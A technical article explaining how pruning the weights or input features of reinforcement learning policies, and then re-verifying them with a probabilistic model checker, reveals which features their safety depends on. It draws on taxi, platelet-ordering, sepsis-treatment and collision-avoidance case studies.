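# Pruning reinforcement learning policies to find the features their safety depends on

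## Policies, features and safety probabilities

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a reward or a penalty after each step, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring more total reward. Training produces a policy, a function that maps the agent's observations to actions. In most recent work, the policy is a neural network with many thousands of weights, and nobody can tell by reading the weights which observations the agent relies on to avoid accidents. One way to find out is pruning, in which a researcher sets some of the weights to zero and compares the probability of an accident before and after. The difference indicates how much the policy's safety depended on the removed weights.

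*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a software tool for training and checking policies, describes a network trained to drive a taxi around a small grid, taking passengers to their destinations without running out of fuel. The network receives the taxi's position, the passenger's location and destination, the fuel level and a few status values, and it chooses among six actions (four directions, pick up, drop). In the printed formula, the penalty is 0 for a completed delivery, 21 for a pick-up, and 21 plus the remaining distance otherwise. The formula doesn't include fuel, but the computed probability that the trained taxi runs out of it is 0.

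A taxi policy might use its fuel gauge to avoid running out of fuel, or it might have learned short routes that make the gauge unnecessary. Both policies could collect the same reward, so the total reward does not show which inputs keep the tank from running empty. Reward may be even less informative about collisions. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a taxi policy trained to earn reward for delivering passengers might not account for collisions.

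Even a reward that includes the danger combines it with other outcomes. In the case study *COOL-MC*, named after the tool, Gross (2026) trained a policy to order platelets for a regional blood bank. Platelets are a blood product that keeps for about five days. The reward penalizes a unit of shortage five times as heavily as a unit that expires. The best average reward in training was −47.13. A manager could not work out from that number how often the blood bank runs out of platelets or whether the policy takes the age of the stock into account.

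### The environment as a Markov decision process

Computing the probability of an accident requires a model of the environment, and the standard choice is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states S, a starting state s₀, a set of actions Act and a transition function Tr, where Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function scores each step. A labelling function marks states with propositions such as "empty" or "collision", which can be used to ask about those states.

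*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) studies policies that treat sepsis, the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. It includes an example with four states, in which state 2 is survival, state 3 is death, and both are final. From state 0, action a₀ leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to state 2 with probability 0.3, while action a₁ leads to state 1 with probability 0.4 and to state 3 with probability 0.6. State 1 has a single action, which leads to state 2 with probability 0.8 and to state 3 with probability 0.2.

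In larger models, a state is a vector of numerical features (f₁, …, f_d). The platelet model has eight: the day of the week, five counts of stock (one for each remaining day of shelf life), the pending order, and a flag that separates the ordering phase of a day from the demand phase. The agent's observation may differ from the state the model stores. In the sepsis model, each state is an integer, and an observation function O maps it to the 47 clinical values that the policy takes as input.

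A memoryless deterministic policy π maps each observation to one action, without using earlier observations. Past events can affect the action only through a feature that records them. The sepsis observations include one such feature, the total fluid given over the previous four hours.

When the policy is a feed-forward network, the observation o passes through a series of layers, each with a weight matrix W and a vector of constants b, the biases:

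h₁ = σ(W⁽¹⁾o + b⁽¹⁾), h₂ = σ(W⁽²⁾h₁ + b⁽²⁾), …, g(o) = W⁽ᵏ⁾hₖ₋₁ + b⁽ᵏ⁾

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately, and g(o) contains one score per action. The policy takes the action with the highest score. Column i of the first matrix W⁽¹⁾ holds all the outgoing weights of feature i, so the feature can affect the output only through them. The platelet network has three hidden layers of 256 neurons, which gives 2,048 weights in the first matrix and more than 130,000 in total in the next two, too many to read one by one.

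### What remains once the policy is fixed

An MDP by itself leaves the choice of action open, so it has no single probability of death or stockout. A policy closes that gap. In every state it picks one action, and only the randomness of the environment is left. The result is the induced Markov chain, with transition probabilities

Tr^π(s, s′) = Tr(s, π(O(s)), s′).

In the four-state example, a policy that picks a₀ at the start leads to death with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A policy that picks a₁ leads there with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68.

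The chain needs to contain only the states that the policy can reach. In the published cases, the resulting reduction in problem size ranges from enormous to almost none. Collision avoidance, the last row, is a game in which an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid.

| Environment | States, MDP | States, chain | Transitions, MDP | Transitions, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 |
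| Platelet ordering (stockout query) | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 20,369,593 | 41,987 |
| Sepsis treatment | 717 | 717 | 112,821 | 35,045 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 |

The policy's actions determine which states come next, so changing a weight may alter one early decision and send the agent into states that the original policy never visited. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) distinguish step-wise questions (does the policy choose an unsafe action in this state?) from multi-step ones (do its actions lead to an unsafe outcome over time?). They note that a policy that is robust at each step can still fail over a long horizon as small errors compound. Computing probabilities on the induced chain answers multi-step questions.

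### Asking for a probability

Informally, a safety property requires that "something bad never happens", as *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it. The software that checks such properties is a probabilistic model checker. It takes a model and a formula, and it returns a verdict or a number. The studies of taxis, patients and platelets all use Storm, which Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, describe in detail. The formulas come from probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a language for questions about how a random process unfolds. Three forms of query cover nearly everything that follows:

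- P=?(◇ empty) asks for the probability that the process *eventually* reaches a state labelled "empty". For the taxi the answer was 0.
- P=?(◇≤B empty) asks the same for the first B steps only. With B = 200, the platelet policy has a stockout probability of 0.029. The bound matters here because the model runs through its weekly schedule forever, and a small recurring risk keeps adding up.
- P=?(φ₁ U φ₂) asks for the probability that φ₁ holds at every step *until* φ₂ becomes true. It can carry a bound as well.

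The until query is the least intuitive and perhaps the most useful. Gross used it to find the probability that, within 200 steps, the blood bank runs out after having at least five units in stock at every earlier step, which was 0.015. Since 2.9% of runs end in a stockout, in about half of those a single jump in demand takes the stock from at least five units to none. In the rest, the stock first dips below five, which would give a human operator some warning.

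A query can also have a threshold in place of the question mark. For example, P≤0.05(◇≤200 empty) is true if the stockout probability is at most 5%, which it is for this policy. For pruning, the probability is more informative than a true-or-false result, so the safety measurement is the probability that the model checker computes on the induced chain. Whether a higher probability is good depends on the label, since it is good for survival but bad for stockout.

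### Computing a probability and estimating one

An alternative is to simulate the policy many times and count the accidents. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) compares this statistical approach with numerical methods, which iteratively compute or approximate the probability over all runs of the model. A statistical method draws finitely many runs and infers from the sample whether the property holds.

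The difference matters when the change being measured is small. A thousand simulated runs would estimate the platelet policy's stockout probability of 0.029 with a standard error of about 0.005. When Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6, that probability moved from 0.029 to 0.0287. Separating those two values by two standard errors would take roughly 2.5 million independent runs of each policy. Rare events are even harder to estimate by simulation. The best possible ordering policy in the same model has a stockout probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one stockout in three billion runs.

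The papers call the computed probabilities exact, but the numerical methods behind them can introduce errors. Model checkers often use value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's probability from those of its successors and stops when the values change very little. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) notes that this common stopping rule can lead to arbitrarily wrong results, and Hensel and colleagues acknowledge that standard value iteration is, strictly speaking, unsound. Storm offers safer variants and exact rational arithmetic. A query bounded at 200 steps mostly avoids the problem because it is fully computed after 200 rounds of updates, leaving only rounding error.

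The other qualification, which seems to me more serious in practice, is that the probability is exact only for the model. The sepsis model takes its transition probabilities from about 17,000 patient records from 2001 to 2012, and anything wrong or outdated in those records can make the result wrong for real patients, even if the computation is flawless.

Exhaustive computation also runs out of memory. On a laptop with 8 GB of RAM, Gross and colleagues' tool could check collision avoidance on an 11 × 11 grid but failed at 12 × 12. Simulation does not need to store the state space, so it remains the fallback for large systems.

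### From compression to explanation

Pruning a trained network means setting chosen weights to zero, which disables the corresponding connections. It is usually done for compression, since a network with fewer active connections can use less memory and computation. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) lists two further uses from supervised learning, better generalisation (citing work from 1989) and resistance to adversarial attacks, and describes the link between pruning and robustness in reinforcement learning as largely unexplored.

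Pruning a network to compress it tests which parts can be removed without loss. The same test could also help explain what a policy relies on. Gross and Spieker used this idea to build VERINTER, a method that verifies a policy before and after pruning. If removing a part changes the measurement for one kind of safety, they infer that the policy relied on that part for that kind of safety, and otherwise that it did not need it. In their example, if removing a taxi's passenger sensor does not change the probability of running out of fuel, they deduce that the passenger feature does not influence this aspect of safety.

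Suppose that a network in the four-state example picks a₀ at the start, and that pruning then removes one feature, such as blood pressure. If the choice depended on that feature, the network switches to a₁ and the probability of death rises from 0.14 to 0.68. The conclusion would be that blood pressure was keeping patients alive. If the network still picks a₀, the probability stays at 0.14, and the conclusion would be that blood pressure did not matter. The claim to be tested is that these intuitive conclusions hold for real networks.

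### What kind of explanation this would be

A local explanation covers a policy's decision in one state, such as why the taxi just turned north, while a global explanation covers its behaviour across all the states it can reach. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) gives a small decision tree as an example of a global explanation, because a reader can understand the whole tree and therefore every prediction the model makes. Pruning a feature gives only one number per query, but that number depends on the policy's decisions throughout the chain, so Gross classes feature pruning as a global sensitivity analysis.

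An explanation of either kind can be convincing and wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the original network makes its decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader, and notes that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies because they can't observe the decision process directly. For example, "the taxi avoids running out of fuel because it monitors the fuel gauge" is highly plausible, but it would be unfaithful if the network didn't use the gauge reading.

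The proxies for faithfulness differ in strictness. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) counts a feature ranking as faithful if the top features are important to the model's prediction and the bottom ones less so. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), most formal versions of faithfulness for feature rankings measure how the output changes when someone perturbs the inputs the explanation marks as important.

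That last proxy is poorly suited to pruning. Removing a feature is itself a perturbation, so a ranking by removal would pass a removal test almost automatically. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) raises a similar worry about explanations that language models write in words. It argues that tests that look only at a model's outputs check whether those outputs are consistent with one another, which is a weaker property than faithfulness. Safety measurements also describe outputs, and a measurement taken after pruning describes the outputs of a different network. To test whether removing a feature shows that the original network relied on it, faithfulness has to mean accuracy about how that network reaches its decisions.

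## How a policy is pruned and verified again

VERINTER takes an MDP, a trained policy and a PCTL formula as input. Gross and Spieker first compute m, the safety measurement of the trained policy. They then set some of the policy's weights to zero and compute m̂, the measurement of the pruned policy, with the same MDP and formula. The effect of pruning is m̂ − m. If the safety measurement is the probability of a collision, a positive effect means that the pruned policy is more likely to collide.

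Both computations run in COOL-MC, the tool behind the taxi results, which builds the induced Markov chain and passes it to Storm.

### Building the chain

The MDP is a text file in PRISM, a modelling language that describes a system by variables and commands. Each command has an action name, a condition on the variables, and a list of possible updates with their probabilities. In the four-state patient example, where s' stands for the next state, the command for action a₀ in state 0 is

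`[a0] s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.3:(s'=2);`

Storm could expand all the commands into the full MDP, but COOL-MC expands only the states that the policy reaches. In the sepsis study, Gross gives pseudocode for this search. It starts at s₀ and treats each state s as follows:

1. If the chain already contains s, or if s is irrelevant to the query, go back.
2. Otherwise, add s to the chain together with its labels.
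3. Give the network the observation O(s) and read off the action a that it selects.
4. For every state s′ with Tr(s, a, s′) > 0, add the transition with its probability and continue the search at s′.

The relevance check makes the chain depend on the query as well as the policy. For example, a stockout query does not need the states after the blood bank runs out of platelets, because later events cannot change the fact that it ran out. In Gross's platelet study, the same policy has a chain of 5,209 states for the stockout query and 5,115 for the query about a full inventory.

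COOL-MC gives the network an observation and gets back an action without analysing the weights, so it can treat a pruned network as just another policy. Pruning can change the measurement only if it changes the selected action in at least one state that the original policy reaches. Otherwise the chain stays the same and the effect is zero, even if every action's score shifts.

After pruning, the search starts again from s₀ with an empty chain, since the pruned policy may reach states that the old chain lacks. A related experiment suggests that counting the states in which pruning changes the action would not be enough. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), language models wrote and edited the weights of small taxi networks. The taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. In one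 run, an edit raised the share of states in which the network chose an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. A few wrong actions in states that the taxi reaches can be enough to break the requirement, even if the network chooses correctly in thousands of other states.

Gross and Spieker also use the second measurement as a test. If the pruned policy violates a limit, such as a collision probability of at most 1%, they conclude that the removed connections are essential for safety. Otherwise, they may be able to prune more.

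### Choosing which weights to remove

Pruning a weight matrix W amounts to multiplying each entry by 0 or 1:

Ŵᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ · Wᵢⱼ, with Mᵢⱼ ∈ {0, 1}.

The matrix M is called a mask. VERINTER accepts any mask, and Gross and Spieker try three ways of choosing one. For a layer with N weights and a fraction p to remove, these are:

- Magnitude pruning sets Mᵢⱼ = 0 if |Wᵢⱼ| ≤ τ. The threshold τ is the value that leaves pN weights at or below it.
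- Random pruning draws a set R of pN positions at random and sets Mᵢⱼ = 0 for every (i, j) in R. The result varies from draw to draw, so Gross and Spieker use a sample of ten.
- Feature pruning applies to the first layer only. To remove feature i, it sets Mⱼᵢ = 0 for every first-layer neuron j, which empties column i of W⁽¹⁾.

Suppose the first layer has two neurons and takes three features as input. The weights into one neuron are 2, 0.1 and −0.5, and the weights into the other are −0.3, 1.2 and 0.4. With p = 1/3, magnitude pruning removes 0.1 and −0.3. Random pruning removes one of the 15 possible pairs of weights, chosen at random. Pruning the first feature removes 2, the largest weight in the layer, and −0.3.

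Only feature pruning tests whether a particular feature matters. Magnitude pruning removes small weights that are usually scattered over many features, so a changed probability shows that some of those weights mattered but not which features did. In the platelet network, pruning one feature removes 256 of the 2,048 first-layer weights, all connected to the same input, such as the number of units with one day of shelf life left.

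Magnitude pruning also assumes that small weights matter less, which is reasonable if all features have a similar range. But if a stock count runs from 0 to 30 and a flag is either 0 or 1, a weight of 0.1 on the count can add 3 to a neuron's input, while a weight of 2 on the flag adds at most 2, yet magnitude pruning would remove the count's weight first. Even so, on the taxi policy's first layer, magnitude pruning removed more connections than random pruning before safety suffered.

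None of the three methods changes the network's biases, which can determine the action by themselves, as the next example shows.

### A vehicle with one sensor

A vehicle has to travel three steps along a road. Before each move, a sensor reading o is 1 (obstacle) with probability 0.2 and 0 (clear) with probability 0.8. If the vehicle moves while o = 1, it collides. If it brakes, it stays where it is and gets a new, independent reading.

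A state consists of the number of steps passed, x, and the current reading, o. There are also two final states, "finished" and "collision", and a start state that only draws the first reading. The policy is a very small network whose only input is o. Its scores are

g_brake(o) = 2o − 1 and g_move(o) = 0.

When o = 1, braking scores 1 and wins. When o = 0, braking scores −1 and the vehicle moves.

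To compute m, the search begins at the start state and reaches (0, 0) and (0, 1). In (0, 0) the vehicle moves, which leads to (1, 0) with probability 0.8 and to (1, 1) with probability 0.2. In (0, 1) it brakes, which leads to (0, 0) with probability 0.8 and back to (0, 1) with probability 0.2. The same pattern repeats at x = 1 and x = 2, except that a move from x = 2 finishes the road. The collision probability is 0 because "collision" is not among the chain's eight states. The vehicle finishes with probability 1 because the chance that the sensor reads 1 forever is zero.

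Feature pruning sets the weight of 2 to zero. The braking score is now 0 · o − 1 = −1 for either reading, so the vehicle always moves. The table compares the two policies at any position before the end.

| State | Original policy | Pruned policy |
|---|---|---|
| (x, 0) | moves on to x + 1 | moves on to x + 1 |
| (x, 1) | brakes, stays at x | moves, collides |

The new chain has nine states because "collision" is now reachable. A reader can compute its probability backwards from the end of the road. Let cₓ be the probability of a later collision for a vehicle at position x that has not yet seen its next reading. At the end c₃ = 0, and before that

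cₓ = 0.2 + 0.8 · cₓ₊₁,

which gives c₂ = 0.2, c₁ = 0.36 and c₀ = 0.488. This agrees with the direct calculation. The pruned vehicle survives only if all three readings are 0, so its collision probability is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The effect of removing o is 0.488 − 0 = 0.488.

The effect of pruning depends on the query. Suppose the query is instead the probability that the vehicle finishes within three actions. The original policy finishes in time only if it never has to brake, which has probability 0.8³ = 0.512. The pruned policy finishes in time only if it never meets an obstacle, which has the same probability. The effect on this query is therefore exactly 0, even though the original network uses the sensor in every decision. The sensor lets the vehicle brake instead of crashing, but the vehicle misses the three-action deadline either way.

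### What "exact" covers

Gross and Spieker say that VERINTER quantifies the effects of pruning exactly. Gross is more cautious in the paper on weights written by language models, where he allows for a small numerical error by setting his probability thresholds 0.0001 below the optimum. Such an error is too small to explain an effect of 0.488, but it might explain an effect in the fifth decimal place.

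The results are also exact only for the model. Suppose that the real sensor misses one obstacle in twenty. The vehicle then sometimes moves into an obstacle on a reading of 0, and its true collision probability is 1 − (0.8/0.81)³, or about 3.7%. The model checker still returns a probability of 0, which is correct for a model with a perfect sensor. The platelet model is similarly simplified because it cuts off daily demand at 20 units. Average demand on a Wednesday is 8, so 21 requests that day would be very unlikely in reality, but the model makes them impossible. In a 2026 case study of a policy that maintains three bridges, Gross computed a 3.5% probability of a safety violation over 20 years from deterioration rates he had made up, and he warns readers not to rely on the absolute figures.

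Within the model, the result holds only for the states that the query covers. Gross's six taxi networks for the basic two-job task all completed both jobs with probability 1. When he extended the episode to a third job, two of them completed it with probability 0, because their faults lay in states that the two-job query does not cover.

The way COOL-MC handles unavailable actions can also affect the result. According to Gross, if a network selects an action that is not available in the current state, the tool takes the first available action in alphabetical order. Pruning could make such cases more common. In the platelet model, an order is available only if it and the current stock total at most 30 units. If a pruned network tried to order 20 units with 15 in stock, COOL-MC would order none, because `pr_0`, the action for ordering nothing, comes first alphabetically. Some of the measured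 rise in stockouts would then come from this rule. The platelet study doesn't report how often this happened, and the version of the tool it used may have had a different rule.

Finally, the computation cannot show what a feature means. The 0.488 is calculated from a weight, a bias and some transition probabilities, and it would be the same if the input were labelled "rain". It also depends on how the sensor was removed, since the pruned network acts as if o were always 0. A more precise computation cannot settle whether 0.488 measures the loss of information about obstacles, because that is a question of interpretation.

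### What the method requires

COOL-MC's strictest requirement is a written model of the environment that includes its transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning alone can work with a simulator that returns the next state without revealing those probabilities. Gross and colleagues let the user train in a separate simulator and verify on a PRISM model. The two need not be formally related, so the user must make sure they describe the same environment.

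States and actions must be discrete. Drug doses, for example, must be grouped into a few levels. The sepsis model has five levels of fluids and five of blood-pressure drugs, which gives 25 actions. The policy must also be memoryless. Gross suggests adding the relevant history to the state as extra features, which increases the number of states and transitions.

The procedure described so far also assumes that the policy is deterministic. Many training algorithms produce a stochastic policy, which gives each action a probability and draws from them. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extend the chain to this case by averaging over the actions:

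Tr^π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′).

The full calculation can give a different result from the shortcut of always taking the most probable action. In a game where a climber must dodge falling objects, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0 and the full calculation gave 1. In collision avoidance, both gave 0.84, but the full calculation built 15,625 states and took 1,325 seconds, while the shortcut built 625 states and took 1.5 seconds.

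Gross trained the hospital policies for sepsis and platelets with proximal policy optimization, the same algorithm that produced the stochastic policies in this comparison, but his definitions treat both hospital policies as deterministic. His probabilities therefore describe a network that always takes its top action. If pruning raises the probability that the network assigns to a dangerous action but leaves that action in second place, the measurement could change in the stochastic chain but not in the deterministic one.

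### How the cost grows

The size of the environment limits the method much more than the size of the network, because COOL-MC only queries the network. In collision avoidance, the agent and the two obstacles each have two coordinates, so an n × n grid gives n⁶ combinations of positions. The figures from Gross and colleagues match this exactly.

| Grid | States in the chain | Transitions | Building (seconds) | Checking (seconds) |
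|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 | 226 |
| 11 × 11 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 | 314 |
| 12 × 12 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 | failed |

Building a chain takes more than ten times as long as checking it, and each pruned policy needs a new one. A study that removes d features one at a time needs d + 1 chains for each query. For the 10 × 10 grid, one chain takes about 56 minutes to build, so testing six coordinates would take about six and a half hours if the pruned policies reach as many states as the original. The taxi chain takes less than five seconds, so a researcher could test dozens of removals in a few minutes.

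Each added variable multiplies the number of possible states. The platelet model's eight features allow about 12.4 billion combinations of values, but the model's rules make most of them unreachable even before a policy is fixed. In the bridge study, each bridge has ten condition grades and four possible treatments, so each added bridge multiplies the combinations of conditions by ten and the joint actions by four.

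A pruned policy might reach many more states than the original, so some pruned versions may not fit into memory even if the baseline does.

### Sampling instead

Simulation, the fallback for chains that are too large, also works when nobody has written a model. The price is a margin of error. Hoeffding's bound, a standard inequality in probability theory, limits how far the observed frequency p̂ is likely to be from the true probability p after n independent runs:

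P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

To keep the error below ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to take

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs (ln(40) / 0.0002). An error of 0.001 takes a hundred times as many, about 1.84 million.

Those figures are for one policy, but the effect of pruning is a difference between two. The difference between two outcomes ranges from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. Doubling the range quadruples the number of runs, so measuring an effect to within 0.01 takes about 73,800 runs of each policy. The bound is conservative because it must hold for every possible p, and rare failures need fewer runs for the same absolute error. But an error of 0.01 is a third of the platelet policy's stockout probability.

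The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of states, so a 12 × 12 grid needs as many as a 100 × 100 one. For a small chain, though, exact computation is better. The platelet policy's chain has only about five thousand states, while 73,800 runs of 200 steps amount to nearly 15 million simulated steps.

Sampling also relaxes the other requirements, since a simulator can handle continuous actions and policies with memory. But it makes queries without a time limit harder to answer, because a run with no collision in its first 10,000 steps may still have one at step 10,001.

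The July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues suggests that these limits are typical of the field. The most mature tools are for step-wise questions. They need no model of the environment, but the running time of the exact ones can grow exponentially with network size. For multi-step questions, Marzari and colleagues identify scalability as the main bottleneck and note that the field has no standard benchmarks. The open problems they list include policies with memory, transformer networks, teams of agents, inaccurate environment models and rare failures over long horizons.

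The exact approach is hard to extend to policies with memory. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one step to the next, so its action depends on earlier observations as well as the current one. One way to verify such a network is to divide its hidden states into finitely many groups and add these groups to the model, but their number can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden state. A researcher can prune a feature of a recurrent policy as easily as one of the taxi's, but would usually have to estimate the effect from simulated runs.

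## What removing single features has shown

Three studies have removed single features from a total of seven trained networks and then verified the policies again. In 2024, Gross and Spieker removed one feature from each of five networks. In two 2026 studies, Gross removed the features one at a time from a network that orders platelets and from one that chooses sepsis treatments.

### One feature in each of five environments

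Gross and Spieker trained their five networks with deep Q-learning, an algorithm that teaches a network to estimate the total future reward of each action. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate. In Freeway the agent has to cross a road, and in Crazy Climber it climbs a wall while objects fall towards it. Avoidance is the grid game with two moving obstacles. In Stock Market the agent starts with some capital and can buy, hold or sell. The table shows the probability that each policy meets a safety requirement before and after Gross and Spieker removed one feature.

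| Environment | Requirement | Feature removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | no collision in 100 steps | x | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Freeway | crosses the road | px0 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Taxi | completes two jobs | passenger_loc_x | 1 | 1 |
| Stock Market | no bankruptcy | sell_price | 1 | 1 |
| Crazy Climber | no fall | px1 | 0 | 0 |

The only large effect is in Avoidance, where x is the agent's horizontal position. Removing it raises the probability of a collision from 0.32 to 0.75. This is roughly what one would expect, since an agent without this information will have trouble avoiding obstacles. The effect in Freeway is −0.01, which is no larger than the difference between the two figures Gross and Spieker give for the unpruned policy's success, 100% in the text and 0.99 in the table.

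The text says the Crazy Climber policy avoids falls, but a probability of 0 for "no fall" would mean that it always falls. Perhaps the number is really the probability of a fall. In the paper on the COOL-MC tool, Gross and colleagues also got 0 for the probability that a Crazy Climber game ends within 15 steps, which is a good result. If the policy never falls, the zero effect of removing the pixel means that the policy can do without it. But the measurement was already at its worst value if the policy always falls, so no removal could have lowered it.

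We also learn little from a removal that has no effect if the feature never varies. A feature that is 0 in every reachable state adds nothing to the first layer, so cutting its weights cannot change an action, whatever the network has learned. This probably doesn't explain the taxi's result. In the environment Gross and colleagues describe, a new passenger appears at random at one of several fixed locations after each job, so the passenger's horizontal coordinate should vary. The pruned taxi still completes both jobs, perhaps by using the vertical coordinate. It may also take detours, which the query wouldn't detect because it doesn't count steps.

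The sell price in Stock Market very likely varies too, but avoiding bankruptcy is easy. Going by the description, an agent that never buys keeps its capital and cannot go bankrupt. A probability of 1 after pruning would be equally consistent with a policy that still trades well and one that has stopped trading. It is unclear from the description whether the pixel in Crazy Climber varies. A pixel is 0 when empty, 1 for the player, 3 for a falling object and 4 for a collision, so a pixel that neither the player nor an object ever reaches would stay at 0.

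Gross and Spieker removed one feature in each of five environments and don't explain how they chose it. These removals are too few to rank any features, since the taxi's observation has about ten entries, Avoidance has seven and Stock Market has five. Fuel might matter far more to the taxi's safety than the passenger's location does, or the taxi might stay safe whichever single feature is removed. Gross and Spieker conclude only that some removals leave safety intact and others compromise it.

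### The ranking depends on the query

The platelet study allows a real comparison because Gross removed each feature of the same network in turn, for two queries. Each day in his model has two steps. The policy first places an order, then the day's demand arrives and the blood bank serves it from the oldest stock. Any leftover units on their last day expire, the remaining stock gets a day older, and the order arrives as fresh stock the next morning. One unit in the model stands for four platelet pools, and the store holds 30 units. The policy can order only from Monday to Friday.

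In Gross's notation, d is the weekday, pend is the pending order, and the stock counts run from x₁ (one day of shelf life left) to x₅ (the freshest units). He trained the network for 25,000 episodes of up to 200 steps, or 100 days. Before pruning, the probability of a stockout within 200 steps is 0.029, and the probability that the store becomes full is 0.0105.

Gross reports the effects as percentage changes from these two baselines. The table below converts them into probabilities.

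| Feature removed | Stockout, change | Stockout, after | Full store, change | Full store, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₅ (freshest) | +1,048% | 0.333 | −3% | 0.0102 |
| x₄ | +883% | 0.285 | +22% | 0.0128 |
| x₃ | only in a chart | – | −7% | 0.0098 |
| x₂ | down by at most 30% | 0.020 or more | +12% | 0.0118 |
| x₁ (oldest) | down by at most 30% | 0.020 or more | +37% | 0.0144 |
| d (weekday) | down by at most 30% | 0.020 or more | negligible | about 0.0105 |
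| pend | 0 | 0.029 | 0 | 0.0105 |

Removing x₅ raises the risk of a stockout from about 3% to one in three, but slightly lowers the probability of a full store. Removing x₁, the oldest stock, raises the probability of a full store more than removing any other feature does, but lowers the probability of a stockout. Which feature this policy's safety depends on most therefore depends on the query. A manager who checked only for stockouts might conclude that removing x₁ would improve the policy.

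The 37% rise from removing x₁ is also less than half as large in absolute terms as a 30% fall in the stockout probability (0.0039 against 0.0087). Gross takes the rise as evidence that the policy uses information about old stock to avoid overstocking, and attributes the fall to "minor decision noise". But these probabilities are computed without any sampling noise, and a change of either size means that the pruned network orders different amounts in states that the original policy reaches. The fall suggests that the original network used the feature in a way that made stockouts more likely, which is quite possible because the trained policy is far from optimal.

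Relative changes also depend on the time limit. If every 100 days carried the same risk, the probability of a stockout over 400 days would be about 0.11 for the original policy and about 0.80 for the policy without x₅. The increase would then be roughly 620% instead of 1,048%.

### What the platelet queries count

In the model, an order placed today arrives before the next morning's count, so the store can be empty in the morning only if the policy ordered nothing the day before. If patients need more platelets on a Wednesday than the blood bank has, that does not count as a stockout if new units arrive for Thursday. Both increases, 1,048% and 883%, must therefore involve days without an order, either weekends or weekdays on which the pruned network ordered nothing.

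A full store requires an even rarer combination of events. The policy may not order more units than the store has space for, so the store can hold 30 units the next morning only if the order filled the free space, there was no demand that day, and nothing expired. Gross treats a full store as potential wastage, although the store can become full only on a day when no units are wasted.

A feature can also act indirectly. On the day before the store becomes full, x₁ has to be 0, since otherwise those units would go to patients or expire. In that state, a network without x₁ places the same order as the original. The 37% increase must therefore come from different orders on earlier days, which bring the pruned policy into such states more often.

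The rules may explain why removing the pending order, pend, has no effect. By the time the policy places an order, yesterday's order has already arrived and become x₅, so pend is either 0, if the model resets it after delivery, or a copy of x₅. If pend is 0, removing it would have exactly zero effect on any network with these inputs, however large the weights on pend. Gross instead suggests that the policy has learned to infer enough from the stock alone.

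A second test, permutation ranking, sometimes ranks pend first, but this may be consistent with the zero effect. Gross leaves the weights unchanged and randomly shuffles one feature's values across the observations. He then labels each state with the feature whose shuffling most often changes the network's action there. The policy takes about 9.5 steps on average to reach a state where pend ranks first. That state could belong to the demand phase, where pend does vary but the model allows only one action, so the network's output has no consequences.

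The weekday result is harder to explain. Friday's order has to cover Saturday to Monday, when demand averages 11.5 units in total, while Monday's order only has to cover Tuesday, when demand averages 5. Gross mentions that without d the policy might fail to build up stock before the weekend, but removing d slightly lowered the stockout probability. One reason might be that the day can be inferred from the stock. On Monday mornings x₄ and x₅ are always 0, because the policy could not order on Saturday or Sunday. Gross concludes that the policy relies mainly on the age of the stock, and less on the weekday or pending orders. For the weekday, that conclusion fits the full-store query better than the stockout query, where removing d did change the probability.

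### A policy that could only get worse

For sepsis, Storm could compute the highest and lowest survival probabilities that any treatment policy can achieve in the model, which are 0.8751 and 0.633. Gross's trained policy reaches the highest. A pruned network is still a policy for the same model, so any removal can lower the survival probability by at most 0.2421 and cannot raise it. The platelet policy, by contrast, had plenty of room for improvement.

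The range that matters in practice may be even smaller. On this benchmark, choosing treatments at random gives a survival probability of about 0.78, so a network could lose all useful information about its patients and reduce their survival probability by only about 0.1.

To bring the network to the optimum, Gross first trained it to imitate an optimal policy computed with Storm, making 65 passes through the data. He then trained it for 25,000 episodes with reinforcement learning and a shield, a safety layer that checks each action before it takes effect. Whenever the network chose a suboptimal treatment, the shield replaced that treatment with a randomly selected optimal one, so the network learned only from optimal treatments.

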